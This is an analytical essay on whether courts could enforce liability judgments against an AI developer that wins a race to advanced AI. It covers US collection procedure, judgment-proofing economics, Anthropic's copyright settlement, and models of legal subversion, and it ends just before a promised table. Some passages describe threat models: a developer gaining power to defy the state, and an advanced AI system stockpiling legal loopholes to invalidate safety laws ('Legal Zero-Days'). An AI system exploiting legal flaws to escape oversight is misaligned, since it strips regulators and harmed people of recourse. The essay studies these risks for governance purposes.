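# Collecting Court Judgments from a Developer That Wins the Race to Advanced AI

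## How a judgment is collected, and what winning an AI race could change

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm done to others. When a court finds a company liable, it usually awards damages, a sum meant to restore the victim to their position before the injury. The prospect of paying damages also gives companies a reason to take care, and some legal scholars see this incentive as a way to govern the companies that develop advanced AI.

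Much of the debate about this idea concerns whether a court would find a developer liable. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), for example, the law professor Anat Lior argues that courts can often infer fault from the circumstances of an accident, without examining how the AI system works internally. But a finding of fault does not by itself get the victim paid. The court must issue a judgment, a final order to pay a stated sum or do a stated thing, and the victim must then collect the money, either through payment by the company or through seizure of its assets.

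A developer deciding how much risk to run has reason to weigh its expected liability, which is the probability of causing harm, times the damages, times the chance of collection (the probability that a developer found liable pays). Economists have long studied defendants who are too poor to pay. A company that finished a race to build advanced AI far ahead of its rivals might pose a different problem, since it could have ample money and also be able to resist collection.

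### From verdict to payment

The steps for collecting a judgment differ between countries. This section describes those used by federal courts in the United States, where several leading developers are based, as an example.

Collection starts from the entry of judgment. When a jury awards a definite sum, the court clerk ordinarily records the judgment without waiting for the judge. The losing party then has 28 days to ask for a new trial or a changed judgment, and the creditor (the person owed payment) normally cannot enforce the judgment for the first 30 days. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure set these periods, as reprinted in *Title VII. Judgment (Rules 54-63)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026).

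An appeal does not by itself extend the 30 days. A company that wants to hold off collection until the appeal ends can post a bond, which is a third party's promise to pay if the appeal fails. The bond normally covers the whole judgment plus interest. Under the rules in the companion chapter, *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* (2026), the bond provider submits to the court's authority, and the creditor can enforce the promise without a new lawsuit. If the developer grows much more powerful during the appeal, the creditor can then collect from the bond provider instead of confronting the developer. However, a bond requires a provider willing to take on the risk. The Florida Bar also describes federal judges' power to delay enforcement without a bond, and the law firm Steptoe notes that this power survived a 2018 revision of the rules. A judge who was certain that a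 very rich developer would pay might see little reason to require a bond.

If the company loses its appeal and still does not pay, the creditor obtains a writ of execution, a court document that directs an officer to collect the judgment from the debtor's property. The creditor may first question the company, its bank or anyone else about what the company owns. According to the U.S. Marshals Service, the federal agency that carries out court orders, a marshal then serves the writ, takes custody of the property, advertises it and sells it. Where state law permits, a marshal can also take the cash from a shop's register. The creditor may have to pay the marshal's costs in advance.

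To reach an AI developer's bank balance, a creditor uses garnishment, an order to someone who holds the debtor's money to hand it over. Federal courts also call this a writ of execution, but the procedure follows state law, according to the U.S. Marshals Service. Terms.Law's *Federal Court Judgment* lists bank levies and examinations of the debtor among the tools available in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. A marshal can also seize and sell data centers and chips. But much of a developer's value lies in its software and staff, which would probably fetch far less at a forced sale than they earn for the company.

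Most of this happens only after judgment. *The Death of Liability*, a 1996 paper by the law professor Lynn LoPucki, lists "enforcement only after judgment" among the basic principles of the liability system. But federal courts can use any state-law remedy for seizing property at the start of a suit. Under a writ of sequestration, according to the U.S. Marshals Service, a marshal holds named property until the court decides what should happen to it.

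Under the federal rules, courts ordinarily enforce a money judgment with a writ of execution rather than by holding the debtor in contempt, which can bring fines or jail. The rules provide for contempt when a party fails to perform a specific act, such as handing over a document or transferring land. In that case the court can also appoint someone else to do the act at the disobedient party's expense, or declare that property within its district has a new owner. Contempt would therefore matter most if a court ordered a developer to do something other than pay, such as stop running a model. An injunction binds the company's officers and employees as well as the company, if they have notice of it, and a court can threaten them personally with contempt.

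All these powers are territorial. A federal writ normally has effect only within the state where the court sits, unless a statute, rule or court order extends it. If the assets are in another country, the creditor has to ask a court there to recognize the judgment and have its own officers enforce it. That court applies its own law and may refuse.

The court therefore relies on someone else at nearly every step. The bond provider has to pay, the marshal has to enter the building, the bank has to release the balance and the foreign judge has to agree. In *Federalist No. 78*, an essay defending the proposed US Constitution, Alexander Hamilton wrote that courts have "neither FORCE nor WILL" and depend on the executive to make their judgments effective. This dependence is hard to see in an ordinary case because banks and companies comply. They expect the state, which is far stronger than they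 are, to act against them if they refuse.

### What winning could mean

The winner of an AI race is the developer that gains a lead its rivals cannot soon close. The winner has a decisive advantage if that lead is large enough for it to prevail over them. The term "decisive advantage" covers two distinct situations that affect a creditor differently.

In its weak form, a decisive advantage is market dominance. The winner sells the best systems, earns most of the profits and can outbid everyone else for chips and staff. It is still a company with bank accounts, buildings, customers and a legal home, so marshals and banks can act against it as they would against any other. It can spend more on lawyers and lobbying than an ordinary defendant, but it also has far more assets that a creditor can take.

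A decisive advantage, in its strong form, would let a developer defy a state. The developer might control systems that the government cannot do without, or have capabilities in cyberattack, persuasion or weapons that make officials unwilling to provoke it. A court could still issue and record a judgment against it. But marshals' authority depends on the expectation that the state would win a confrontation, and that expectation would no longer hold.

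There are many positions in between. A company could be too weak to resist a government determined to collect, but important enough that the government would prefer not to try. The chance of collection could therefore fall well before any developer reached the strong form.

### Cannot pay, cannot be reached, not pursued

The best-understood reason a judgment goes uncollected is the defendant's lack of assets, not its power. A defendant is judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the damages. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with assets of $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000. If the accident has a one in a hundred chance of happening, the expected harm is $1,000, but the expected penalty is only $300. A $500 safeguard that eliminates the risk would be worth buying for society, but a purely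 self-interested person would not buy it.

Shavell models the general case. Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, L the loss if an accident occurs, and y the injurer's assets. Society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible. Under strict liability, an injurer is liable for any harm it causes, however careful it was. If it is indifferent to risk and its assets are less than the loss, it minimizes x + p(x)y instead. The smaller its assets, the less care it takes, and if its assets are below some level, it takes none.

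The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where the injurer pays only if it failed to take proper care. Taking proper care then removes the liability rather than just making an accident less likely, so some injurers who could not pay in full still find it worthwhile. Limited assets also affect whether a party undertakes a risky activity at all. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses because the utility could never lose more than its $100 million.

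The same limit applies to AI companies. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, damages give a company no financial reason to avoid the part of a harm that exceeds what the company is worth. Insurance raises that limit, but Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, said in AXRP's episode *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that existing liability policies tended to top out at around $10 billion. The host, Daniel Filan, noted that US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so such a policy would cover roughly 1,000 deaths, and Weil agreed with the order of magnitude. On the same figures, damages for an accident that killed a million people would be a thousand times what the policy covers.

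Collection can also fail when a defendant has enough assets but the creditor cannot reach them. Companies can arrange this lawfully. According to Schwarcz's summary in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing*, LoPucki argued that firms were eroding liability by selling their future income, selling property and leasing it back, and placing their liabilities in subsidiaries with few assets. *Corporate judgment proofing*, White's critical response to LoPucki, also lists secured loans and foreign havens for assets, which LoPucki discusses too. White found no sign in the data that companies were using such techniques more often, so the opportunity may matter less in practice than in theory. A developer with a decisive advantage in the strong form would not need these techniques, because no officer would be able to seize its assets even if they were in plain view.

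Finally, perhaps nobody will pursue the claim. Victims may decide that a suit would cost more than it would bring in, or that the courts are too slow, as Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (2005). Some never learn whom to sue. In an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, and the victim may never discover that AI was involved. After a race, customers and governments that depend on the winner might also choose not to press their claims.

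The reason a judgment might go uncollected affects how much a developer expects to pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that limited assets cap damages, while a chance of never facing a court reduces them proportionally. The same reasoning applies to a developer that might lose in court and still avoid paying. The table continues Shavell's example by comparing a defendant that has only $30,000 with one that has ample assets but only a 30% chance of having to pay.

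| Damages owed | Payment by a defendant with $30,000 | Expected payment by a rich defendant with a 30% chance of collection |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| $100,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $30,000 | $300,000 |

The poor defendant pays small claims in full but has no financial reason to keep a large accident from becoming larger. The rich defendant underpays on every claim but still saves money by making accidents less severe. Cutting the harm from $1,000,000 to $100,000 lowers its expected payment by $270,000. A developer that falls behind in an AI race may come to resemble the poor defendant, while the winner may come to resemble the rich one. But if the winner's advantage is of the strong kind, the share of the harm it expects to pay could fall from 30% to almost nothing, along with its incentive to reduce that harm.

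### The exchange on LessWrong

In 2024, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum that has long discussed AI risk, raised the possibility that a developer could escape a judgment by winning. Weil had posted a summary of a proposal to hold AI developers strictly liable and to add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, for near misses. These are accidents that cause compensable harm and could easily have been catastrophes. The commenter feared that this would discourage only small incidents, and only if the offender did not "attain control of the future" before the courts had resolved a huge and complex case amid the disruption caused by the incident.

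Weil accepted a narrower version of the worry, replying that the proposal would work poorly if warning shots are rare or if key decision-makers expect them to be rare. Weil said it could deter large incidents, but only those related to smaller, more likely ones, and that it was unclear whether any politically viable policy would do much about the remaining risks.

This answer shifts attention to the period when the developer is still an ordinary company. If it expects to cause a few small accidents then, it can expect to pay for them while marshals and banks can still act against it, and power it gains later won't help. The commenter's point about speed still applies, because an injury claim may take years to reach a final judgment. A lawsuit over an early accident could still be in court when the developer pulls ahead. Weil's reply covers the scenario in which no small accident comes first,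 but does not address an early accident whose judgment arrives too late.

In the original post, Weil had come closer to addressing the problem of speed, warning that if AI capabilities rose very abruptly, courts would not have time to decide enough early liability cases to teach developers to expect liability. Legislation could help by setting out in advance what developers would owe, but they would still have to judge for themselves whether anyone could make them pay. Another comment in the same discussion suggested that a company able to kill millions of people or disrupt the world economy would in effect be a geopolitical superpower, and might care much less about national laws.

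### Where Weil thinks enforcement fails

A few months after the AXRP interview, Weil (2024) set out the weaknesses of the approach more systematically in *The limits of liability*, which still argues that liability should be the centerpiece of AI governance. Some of the limits it lists arise before any judgment exists. Election interference, for instance, is unlikely to give anyone a legal claim. Three others affect whether a claimant could enforce an award.

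One is the size of the harm. Weil calls a risk uninsurable if it could cause harm so large that no court could practically enforce an award for it. In the AXRP interview, Weil described a wider class of "practically non-compensable" harms, which also includes human extinction and disasters that leave no functioning legal system. In the LessWrong discussion, Weil estimated that making each responsible party liable for the full amount would raise the largest payable harm, but by less than a factor of ten.

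Strict liability in one country may also drive AI development to countries with weaker rules. A foreign developer would still be liable for injuries it caused in the stricter country, but victims could have trouble collecting if it kept few assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which each country's courts enforce the other's liability judgments. Such a treaty would help against a developer that had simply put its money elsewhere, but much less if the host government regarded the developer as a national asset, because that government would have to carry out the seizure.

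The last of the three is government. Many governments are immune from liability by default, and Weil expects many legislative proposals to keep exempting them. Even a government that waived its immunity would be hard to deter with damages, since officials respond more to political incentives than to economic ones. Weil therefore thinks liability would be a weak tool if states nationalize the major AI developers as the technology grows more powerful.

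None of the three limits applies to a private winner with a decisive advantage. It could have enough money to pay, keep that money in the country where it caused the harm, and have no legal protection. Collection would then depend on whether the responsible officials were still able and willing to enforce the judgment.

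## The view that the winner could be made to pay

Winning an AI race could make a developer easier to collect from. The winner would probably have more money than almost any company before it, so it would be less likely to be judgment-proof. It would also have more bank accounts, buildings, contracts and customers than its rivals, and a court can act on all of these.

### Wealth and the judgment-proof problem

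Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, asked whether leading AI companies could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, chose that sum because it is about the most commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could pay, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

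Trout was less sure about the startups, which would probably end up "very judgment-proof or not at all". Most of their assets were algorithms, brands and their employees' knowledge, which are hard to turn into cash when a company fails. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion. OpenAI was worth $300 billion but had lost an estimated $5 billion in 2024. Trout thought that a $20 billion liability would plausibly bankrupt many of the other startups, but that these two might manage to pay it by raising more money, if the claim did not scare off investors.

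It was doubtful in mid-2025 that Anthropic could pay such a sum, but its success since then means that it now could. Its initial public offering in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, about four times Trout's test figure, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

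Some harms would still be too large for the winner to pay for. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that misuse or malfunction of AI could bankrupt even the richest developers. In one example, a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of a disaster, which would do $1 trillion of damage after the cautious release and $5 trillion after the more profitable one. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the cautious release.

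Faced with the same choice, a developer worth $3 trillion would expect to pay $10 billion for the cautious release and $30 billion for the profitable one, which gives it a $20 billion incentive to choose the cautious release. The victims of the larger disaster would still be $2 trillion short of full compensation.

Ramakrishnan also gives an example that includes the cost of safety measures, in which a catastrophe would cause $200 billion in damages and the developer has $5 billion. The table adds the cost of each set of measures to the developer's expected payment under strict liability, and extends the example to a winner worth $3 trillion.

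| Safety measures | Cost | Remaining risk | Total expected cost with $5 billion in assets | Total expected cost with $3 trillion in assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

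The smaller developer does best with the basic measures, while the winner does best with the comprehensive ones, which leave a tenth as much risk. Like Shavell, Ramakrishnan finds that limited assets weaken incentives less under a negligence rule, and therefore prefers negligence to strict liability. But judging by the figures, much of this problem seems to disappear once the developer is rich, provided it expects the court to collect.

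Trout doubts that insolvency is the main problem. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident, because the race for market share matters more to them. If Trout is right, a winner's wealth would help victims get compensation but would not make the developer much more careful beforehand.

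### Wealth that depends on the courts

Much of a company's wealth consists of legal rights. A share is a right against a company, and a bank balance is a debt that the bank owes. A contract with a customer has value partly because a court would order the customer to pay, and a patent because a court would order anyone copying the invention to stop. A developer that defied a judgment would still want the same courts to enforce other people's obligations to it.

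If the developer sues a customer over an unpaid bill and wins, a creditor can try to seize the proceeds. The developer could keep using the courts, but creditors could try to collect anything the courts awarded it.

The company's owners have a similar problem. Founders and early investors hold much of their wealth in its shares, and buyers pay for those shares because they expect courts to protect shareholders' votes and dividends. If managers can ignore a court judgment won by a creditor, they can also ignore one won by a shareholder. Investors who noticed this would probably pay less for the shares, even if they didn't care about the creditor.

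This argument is weaker for assets that a company can use even if no one else recognizes its ownership. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, work on any suitable computer, whoever legally owns them. A developer that drew its power mainly from weights and from chips in its own buildings might give up much of its legal wealth and still have what it wanted. But it would have to stop borrowing, selling shares and billing customers, and today's developers are far from that point. According to Ramakrishnan, the leading developers and their cloud partners are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of systems.

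### What the winner would need from others

AI systems run in data centers, which take up land, use a lot of electricity and cannot be moved abroad quickly. Ramakrishnan notes that several leading developers also work closely with cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. A marshal cannot sell chips that a developer only rents, but freezing the developer's bank accounts may leave it unable to pay its cloud provider, which can then cut it off. Trout could not tell whether xAI owned or rented the 200,000 Nvidia chips in its Colossus supercomputer, so a creditor might also have to find out whether a developer owns its chips.

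The developer also depends on its employees. Many work in California, where agreements not to join a competitor are void. Trout recalls that more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave for Microsoft in 2023 when the board tried to remove Altman. Trout sees this mobility as a problem for creditors, because a failing company's employees, its most valuable asset, can leave. But it could also discourage a company from defying a court. Engineers who hold shares, or who fear that a judge will hold them personally in contempt, may not want to stay if it does.

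Customers matter because they supply the developer's revenue, and most of them have assets and offices that a court can reach. None of the outside parties would have to choose to oppose the developer. A bank or cloud provider would only have to follow its usual practice of obeying court orders and cutting off clients who do not pay.

### A $50 billion judgment against a developer that refuses to pay

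Suppose a US court orders a developer worth $3 trillion to pay $50 billion. The developer loses its appeal, has posted no bond and refuses to pay. It has the weak form of decisive advantage, meaning it dominates the market but cannot defy the state by force.

The judgment is about 1.7% of the developer's value. The developer could raise that much by selling new shares, since Anthropic raised more when it went public at a lower valuation. Because the developer could pay, it has to decide whether refusing would cost it less.

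Suppose a developer worth V refuses to pay a judgment of J. It has a chance q of never having to pay, and refusing loses it a share d of its value. If the refusal fails, it still has to pay J. Refusing therefore saves it qJ on average and costs it dV, so it gains only if d is less than qJ/V. Even if it were certain to escape payment, a lasting fall of more than 1.7% in its value would cost its owners more than the judgment. With a 30% chance of escape, refusing would lose them money if the fall were more than 0.5%, or $15 billion.

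The creditor would probably begin with the developer's bank accounts. Suppose the developer has $40 billion in American accounts. A bank that receives a garnishment order will normally freeze the balance, because it may have to pay the creditor itself if it lets the money go. To prevent this, the developer would have to move its cash abroad before the order arrived, but courts can often undo transfers that a debtor makes to avoid a creditor. After moving the cash, the developer would also have trouble using ordinary banks to pay staff, power bills and chip suppliers. Loan agreements commonly treat a large unpaid judgment as a default, so lenders could demand early repayment too.

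A developer that hid cash in a sister company might still lose it. Brazil's Supreme Court took money from the satellite company Starlink to cover fines that the social network X owed, though American courts are usually more reluctant to treat related companies as one.

**Receivables** are sums that customers owe for services they have already received. If the developer bills $300 billion a year and customers take two months to pay, they owe it about $50 billion at any time, as much as the whole judgment. The creditor can ask the court to order those customers to pay the creditor instead. A customer that ignored the order and paid the developer might have to pay twice. In California, a court can also order a debtor to assign its rights to future payments.

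The developer could cut off customers that complied, but it would lose their business, and some would move to its rivals. It could also ask for payment in advance or through a foreign affiliate, but large customers would want to know why, and some would start looking for another supplier.

If these two steps worked, the bank balances and a fifth of the receivables would cover the creditor's $50 billion. The creditor would need the remaining steps only if the developer had emptied its accounts and rerouted its billing.

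Large companies often hold data centers, patents and foreign businesses through subsidiaries. If a court sells the shares in a subsidiary, the buyer gains control of everything the subsidiary owns, and no one has to physically remove any hardware. Delaware law treats the shares of Delaware corporations as located in Delaware, so a court there can act even if the parent company keeps its records elsewhere.

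Suppose one subsidiary owns data centers worth $60 billion, and a forced sale of its shares brings in $50 billion. The developer would have lost $10 billion more than if it had paid, and the buyer might be a rival that wanted the computing power. To resist, the developer would have to keep the new owner out of the buildings while the power company and the local police treated the new owner as the lawful one. The creditor's main difficulty would be any earlier loans secured by the data centers, because the shares would then fetch only what was left after those debts.

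The court could also appoint a receiver, a person who takes charge of a debtor's property on the court's behalf. The receiver might only collect license fees, or might run the whole business until the creditor was paid. For a developer still trying to stay ahead, having a receiver run the business would probably be worse than losing $50 billion. An outsider would see its contracts and research plans, decide which bills to pay first, and be able to delay spending on the next model.

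The developer could withhold passwords or hide copies of its weights, and a receiver might not know how to run its systems without help from the developer's engineers. A judge might therefore hesitate to appoint a receiver, because a clumsy takeover could interrupt services that millions of people use or leave a dangerous system poorly guarded.

Courts do not ordinarily use contempt to collect a debt, but a company that refused to cooperate with a receiver would be disobeying a direct order and could be held in contempt. If the judge fined the company $1 million for the first day and doubled the daily fine every day after that, the total would pass $50 billion on the sixteenth day. An appeals court might well reduce such a fine, and any fine on the company is one more debt to collect from the same assets. Jail for its officers would be harder to withstand, because an executive would be risking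 prison to save the shareholders 1.7% of the company's value.

The developer in this example does badly by refusing to pay because the judgment is small compared with what it could lose. If the judgment were $2.5 trillion, a developer with a 30% chance of escaping payment would gain from refusing as long as it lost less than 25% of its value. The argument from wealth and dependence is therefore strongest for accidents that the winner could easily pay for, and weakens as the harm approaches the scale of the catastrophes that liability is supposed to help prevent.

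### Anthropic's copyright settlement

Anthropic, a leading developer, is already paying a large claim. Authors sued it in 2024 for downloading pirated books, which it used to train its Claude models. It told a court that it felt "inordinate pressure" to settle because a trial could have exposed it to as much as $1 trillion in damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025).

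In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), filed on September 5, 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in four installments. It owed $300 million within five business days of the court's preliminary approval and another $300 million within five business days of final approval. The other two installments, of $450 million each plus interest, were due within 12 and 24 months of preliminary approval.

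The agreement also limited Anthropic's ability to delay payment. Anthropic had to keep to the payment schedule even if someone appealed the final approval. If it raised at least $5 billion by selling preferred stock, or at least $10 billion in an initial public offering (IPO), it would have to make the next $450 million payment early, in most cases within 30 days.

A judge gave the $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. Authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Three law firms and a member of the class appealed in August, but the law firms objected only to the decision on lawyers' fees, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

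The official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, listed the first payments to claimants, about 70% of each award, as expected the week of November 23. Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026) reported on November 28 that the money had started to arrive, at $2,203.56 per book. By then, Anthropic's IPO had raised about eight times the $10 billion that triggered early payment under the agreement. The company therefore owed its last $450 million within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). Without the IPO, it could have waited until September 2027.

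These events fit the argument from wealth. The settlement equals 2.5% of the $60 billion valuation that Trout used, although Anthropic's valuation had already risen by the time it signed. The settlement is less than 0.1% of the company's value after its first day of trading. Anthropic's success made the debt easier to pay and made the last payment due sooner.

The settlement is weaker evidence about a developer that refuses to pay. Anthropic agreed to the sum, so no marshal had to seize its assets. It evidently believed that a court could enforce a much larger award, but it may also have wanted to end a potentially ruinous lawsuit before it sold shares to the public. Most importantly, Anthropic held no decisive advantage. It had strong rivals, needed investors' money, and could not have defied an American court, so its conduct is a poor guide to what a developer would do once it no longer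 needed investors or feared rivals.

### If AI replaced the staff and suppliers

A winner might not depend on other people for long. Ramakrishnan notes that some of the field's leading researchers and executives expect AI agents more capable than any human in substantially all fields within the decade. A developer with such agents could use them to replace its engineers, accountants and lawyers. Nobody could then threaten to leave for a competitor, and far fewer people would risk being held in contempt of court. If the agents could also design chips and direct robots that built factories and power plants, the developer might eventually need few suppliers and little income from customers, so freezing its bank accounts would accomplish much less.

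The reply is that AI workers depend on hardware even more than human workers do. An engineer can take a laptop to another state, but an AI agent stops when its data center loses power, unless another copy is running elsewhere. A government that could reach the developer's data centers could stop most of the developer's AI workforce at once, which it could not do with thousands of people. Copies in other countries would weaken this reply, but they would also need a lot of hardware, on land that some other government controls.

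Suppliers would also be harder to replace than staff. Chip production relies on specialized machines and materials from many countries, and a developer would need land, permits and construction contracts to build its own supply chain. Until then, a court could still block its purchases or seize the new plants. AI might shorten this period a great deal, but the developer would probably replace its office workers well before it could do without outside chips and power. In the meantime, it would have fewer employees who could refuse its orders, but it would depend on suppliers about as much as before.

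Collection would be a different task, though, if the developer had few employees, its own power supply and no need for a bank. A creditor of today's developers mostly needs banks and customers to follow routine orders, but here someone would have to enter the data center or cut its cables. Officers would do that only with firm backing from the government, which might itself be using the developer's systems.

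Money would also matter less to such a developer if it no longer needed to buy much from anyone. The prospect of losing $50 billion would then give it little reason to be careful, even if a court could still raise the sum by selling its chips. The threat of losing the chips might deter it more than the damages would.

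## The view that the winner could outspend or overpower the courts

A winner rich enough to pay a judgment could also afford to fight it. It could hire more lawyers than its opponents, drag out a case for years and lobby for a change in the law. Some researchers go further and argue that the leaders of a company with sufficiently advanced AI could overpower the state that enforces court rulings. A company with the weak form of decisive advantage might outspend everyone who sued it, but it would need the strong form to defy the state by force.

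### A $10 trillion search for loopholes

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike used the argument about spending to criticize the Windfall Clause, a proposed commitment by developers to give away a share of any extremely large profits from AI. Leike argued that if a developer signed the clause and later made $11 trillion in a year, it would be rational for the developer to spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for that year alone. Lawyers would have drafted the clause long before, when nobody knew whether the windfall would come. Even if they had $10 million, which Leike thought an insanely high budget for drafting, the developer could outspend them by a million to one.

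Leike said the numbers were made up, and the $10 trillion is probably too high. A developer gains nothing by spending more than the clause would cost it. If the clause took half of the $11 trillion, the developer would have reason to spend at most $5.5 trillion. But that is still 550,000 times the drafting budget, so the correction barely affects the argument.

Leike looked for legal battles in which one side had spent a million times as much as the other, and found nothing close. In the Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement, cigarette companies agreed to pay US states $206 billion over 25 years. The states' legal fees exceeded $8 billion, so they would have outspent the companies a million to one only if the companies had spent about $8,000 on their defense.

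The "McLibel" case was more lopsided. In 1990, McDonald's sued two people who had handed out leaflets accusing it of destroying rainforests and mistreating animals. One earned at most £65 a week from bar work and the other was unemployed. They represented themselves without legal aid and spent about £30,000 over ten years, while McDonald's allegedly spent several million dollars. The judge upheld some of their criticisms but ordered them to pay £40,000, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the trial had been unfair. The company outspent its opponents by less than a thousand to one. Leike concluded that nobody knows whether a legal system would still work at a million to one, partly because a side with that much more money can probably keep the dispute out of court.

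The tobacco case also shows that claimants with a large claim can pay their lawyers out of what they win. The states' lawyers earned so much because their fees depended on winning, yet their $8 billion was only about 4% of the $206 billion settlement. At the same rate, the $50 billion judgment in the earlier example would support $2 billion of legal work. The developer would have no reason to spend more than $50 billion, or 25 times as much, to avoid the judgment. That imbalance is much smaller than the one in McLibel.

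Leike's ratio is so extreme because the drafters have to finish before the developer has made its money. Accident victims, by contrast, hire lawyers after the harm, when both sides know how much is at stake. The same problem would still affect any rule written in advance, including a liability statute or an insurance requirement. Legislators would have to write such a rule with today's budgets and expect a much richer company to search it for flaws.

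### Does more money keep buying better results?

One reader of Leike's critique replied that legal spending has diminishing returns. Once a company has examined all the evidence and hired excellent lawyers, the result depends mostly on the judge, the jury and the facts. On a $50 billion claim, spending another $1 billion on legal work is worth it only if it raises the chance of avoiding payment by at least two percentage points. A company that already had the best lawyers might struggle to find legal work that would help that much.

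This reply is more convincing for a dispute over what happened in an accident than for a search for loopholes. The search can cover the whole body of law, and it has to succeed only once. AI might keep finding flaws long after human lawyers ran out of ideas. *Legal Zero-Days* (2025) takes its title from the computer security term for a flaw that defenders do not yet know about. It describes a scenario in which an advanced AI system discovers legal flaws that invalidate AI safety laws or throw regulators into administrative chaos. The system could also save up these flaws and use several at once when they would do the most damage. Legislators can close a loophole after someone uses it, but that may be too late for the creditor in that case.

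Another reader questioned whether the developer's opponents would stay poor. AI capable of producing trillions in profit would probably make the whole economy grow, so governments would have more to spend even if the developer paid no tax. Other companies might also have grown to a comparable size. The same reader was unsure how much this would help, because some companies have become much richer than some states, and a government that benefited from the AI might not make enforcement a priority.

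Cullen O'Keefe, who helped write the Windfall Clause proposal, answered that the clause's drafters could choose a recipient capable of taking the developer to court. The worst arrangement would be to give a very large number of people a small claim each, since they would have trouble acting together. O'Keefe preferred one recipient or a few, who would have enough at stake to pay for a lawsuit. The clause could also require the developer to cover the legal costs of anyone enforcing it, and could include standard loan-agreement terms on accounting and on where the company is legally based. O'Keefe thought the best option would be to turn the right to payment into a security that investors could hold.

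A model of corrupt courts supports this emphasis on who the opponent is. In *The Injustice of Inequality*, Glaeser, Scheinkman and Shleifer (2002) have both sides offer bribes to a judge. A side that pays and then loses can punish the judge by revealing the bribe. A plaintiff with a good case wins if the value the judge places on ruling correctly is greater than the damage the defendant could do to the judge minus the damage the plaintiff could do.

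Suppose V is 10 and the defendant's power is 50. A plaintiff with a power of 5 loses because the gap of 45 is greater than 10. If a plaintiff with a power of 45 brings the same claim, the gap is only 5, so the judge follows the law even though the defendant is as powerful as before. The model also implies that many weak victims never sue, since a lawsuit costs money and they expect to lose.

Glaeser and colleagues found some support for the model in data from many countries, where inequality slowed growth more if the rule of law was weak. This evidence is indirect because it concerns national economies, not the outcomes of lawsuits. If the model is right, a winner's wealth would matter less against a state or a large insurer than against scattered individuals.

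O'Keefe's solution is harder to apply to accidents, because no one can choose the victims in advance the way the drafters of a contract can choose who will receive the money. Victims can join a class action, and an insurer that has compensated them can often sue in their place. A state can also sue over its own losses, as the states did with tobacco. Each of these lawsuits would have more money and staff behind it than a victim could provide alone, though a state might have its own reasons not to sue.

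### A model of companies that can buy their way out

In *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) developed a model of how large a company would have to be before liability stopped working, if courts and companies both have limits. They wanted to explain why the United States shifted much of the control of business from courts to regulatory agencies between 1887 and 1917.

Glaeser and Shleifer argue that the big companies of the period had so much more money than their opponents that they could avoid legal penalties by spending on delay, influence, intimidation or bribery (**subversion of justice**). Existing theories predicted instead that lawsuits would work better as companies grew richer, because they treated defendants' inability to pay as the main weakness of liability.

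In the model, a company of scale S can take a precaution that costs C per unit of output, or SC in total. The precaution lowers the probability of an accident from P1 to P2. The law can use a penalty F to encourage it in three ways:

- Under strict liability, the company pays F after any accident. It expects to pay P1F without the precaution, and SC + P2F with it. The precaution is cheaper only if F is greater than SC/(P1 − P2).
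- Under negligence, the company pays F only if it skipped the precaution and an accident followed. It compares SC with P1F, so F must be greater than SC/P1.
- Under inspection, a regulator has a probability p of catching a company that skipped the precaution, whether or not an accident has happened. F must be greater than SC/p.

Suppose the company can escape any penalty by spending X. It will never pay more than X, so raising the penalty above X has no effect. Each rule therefore works only if the penalty it needs is below X. Dividing by S, this means X/S must be greater than C/(P1 − P2) for strict liability, C/P1 for negligence and C/p for inspection.

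Suppose a precaution costs $1 per unit and cuts the probability of an accident from 2% to 1%, and a regulator catches half of all violations. For the precaution to be worth taking, the penalty must be at least $100 under strict liability, $50 under negligence and $2 under regulation. Strict liability needs the largest penalty because the precaution lowers the company's chance of paying by only one percentage point. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution isn't liable, so the whole 2% chance of paying disappears. The regulator's fine needs to be only twice what the company saved by skipping the precaution, because half of all violations are caught.

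The table shows what happens as a company grows, if escaping a penalty always costs $1 billion.

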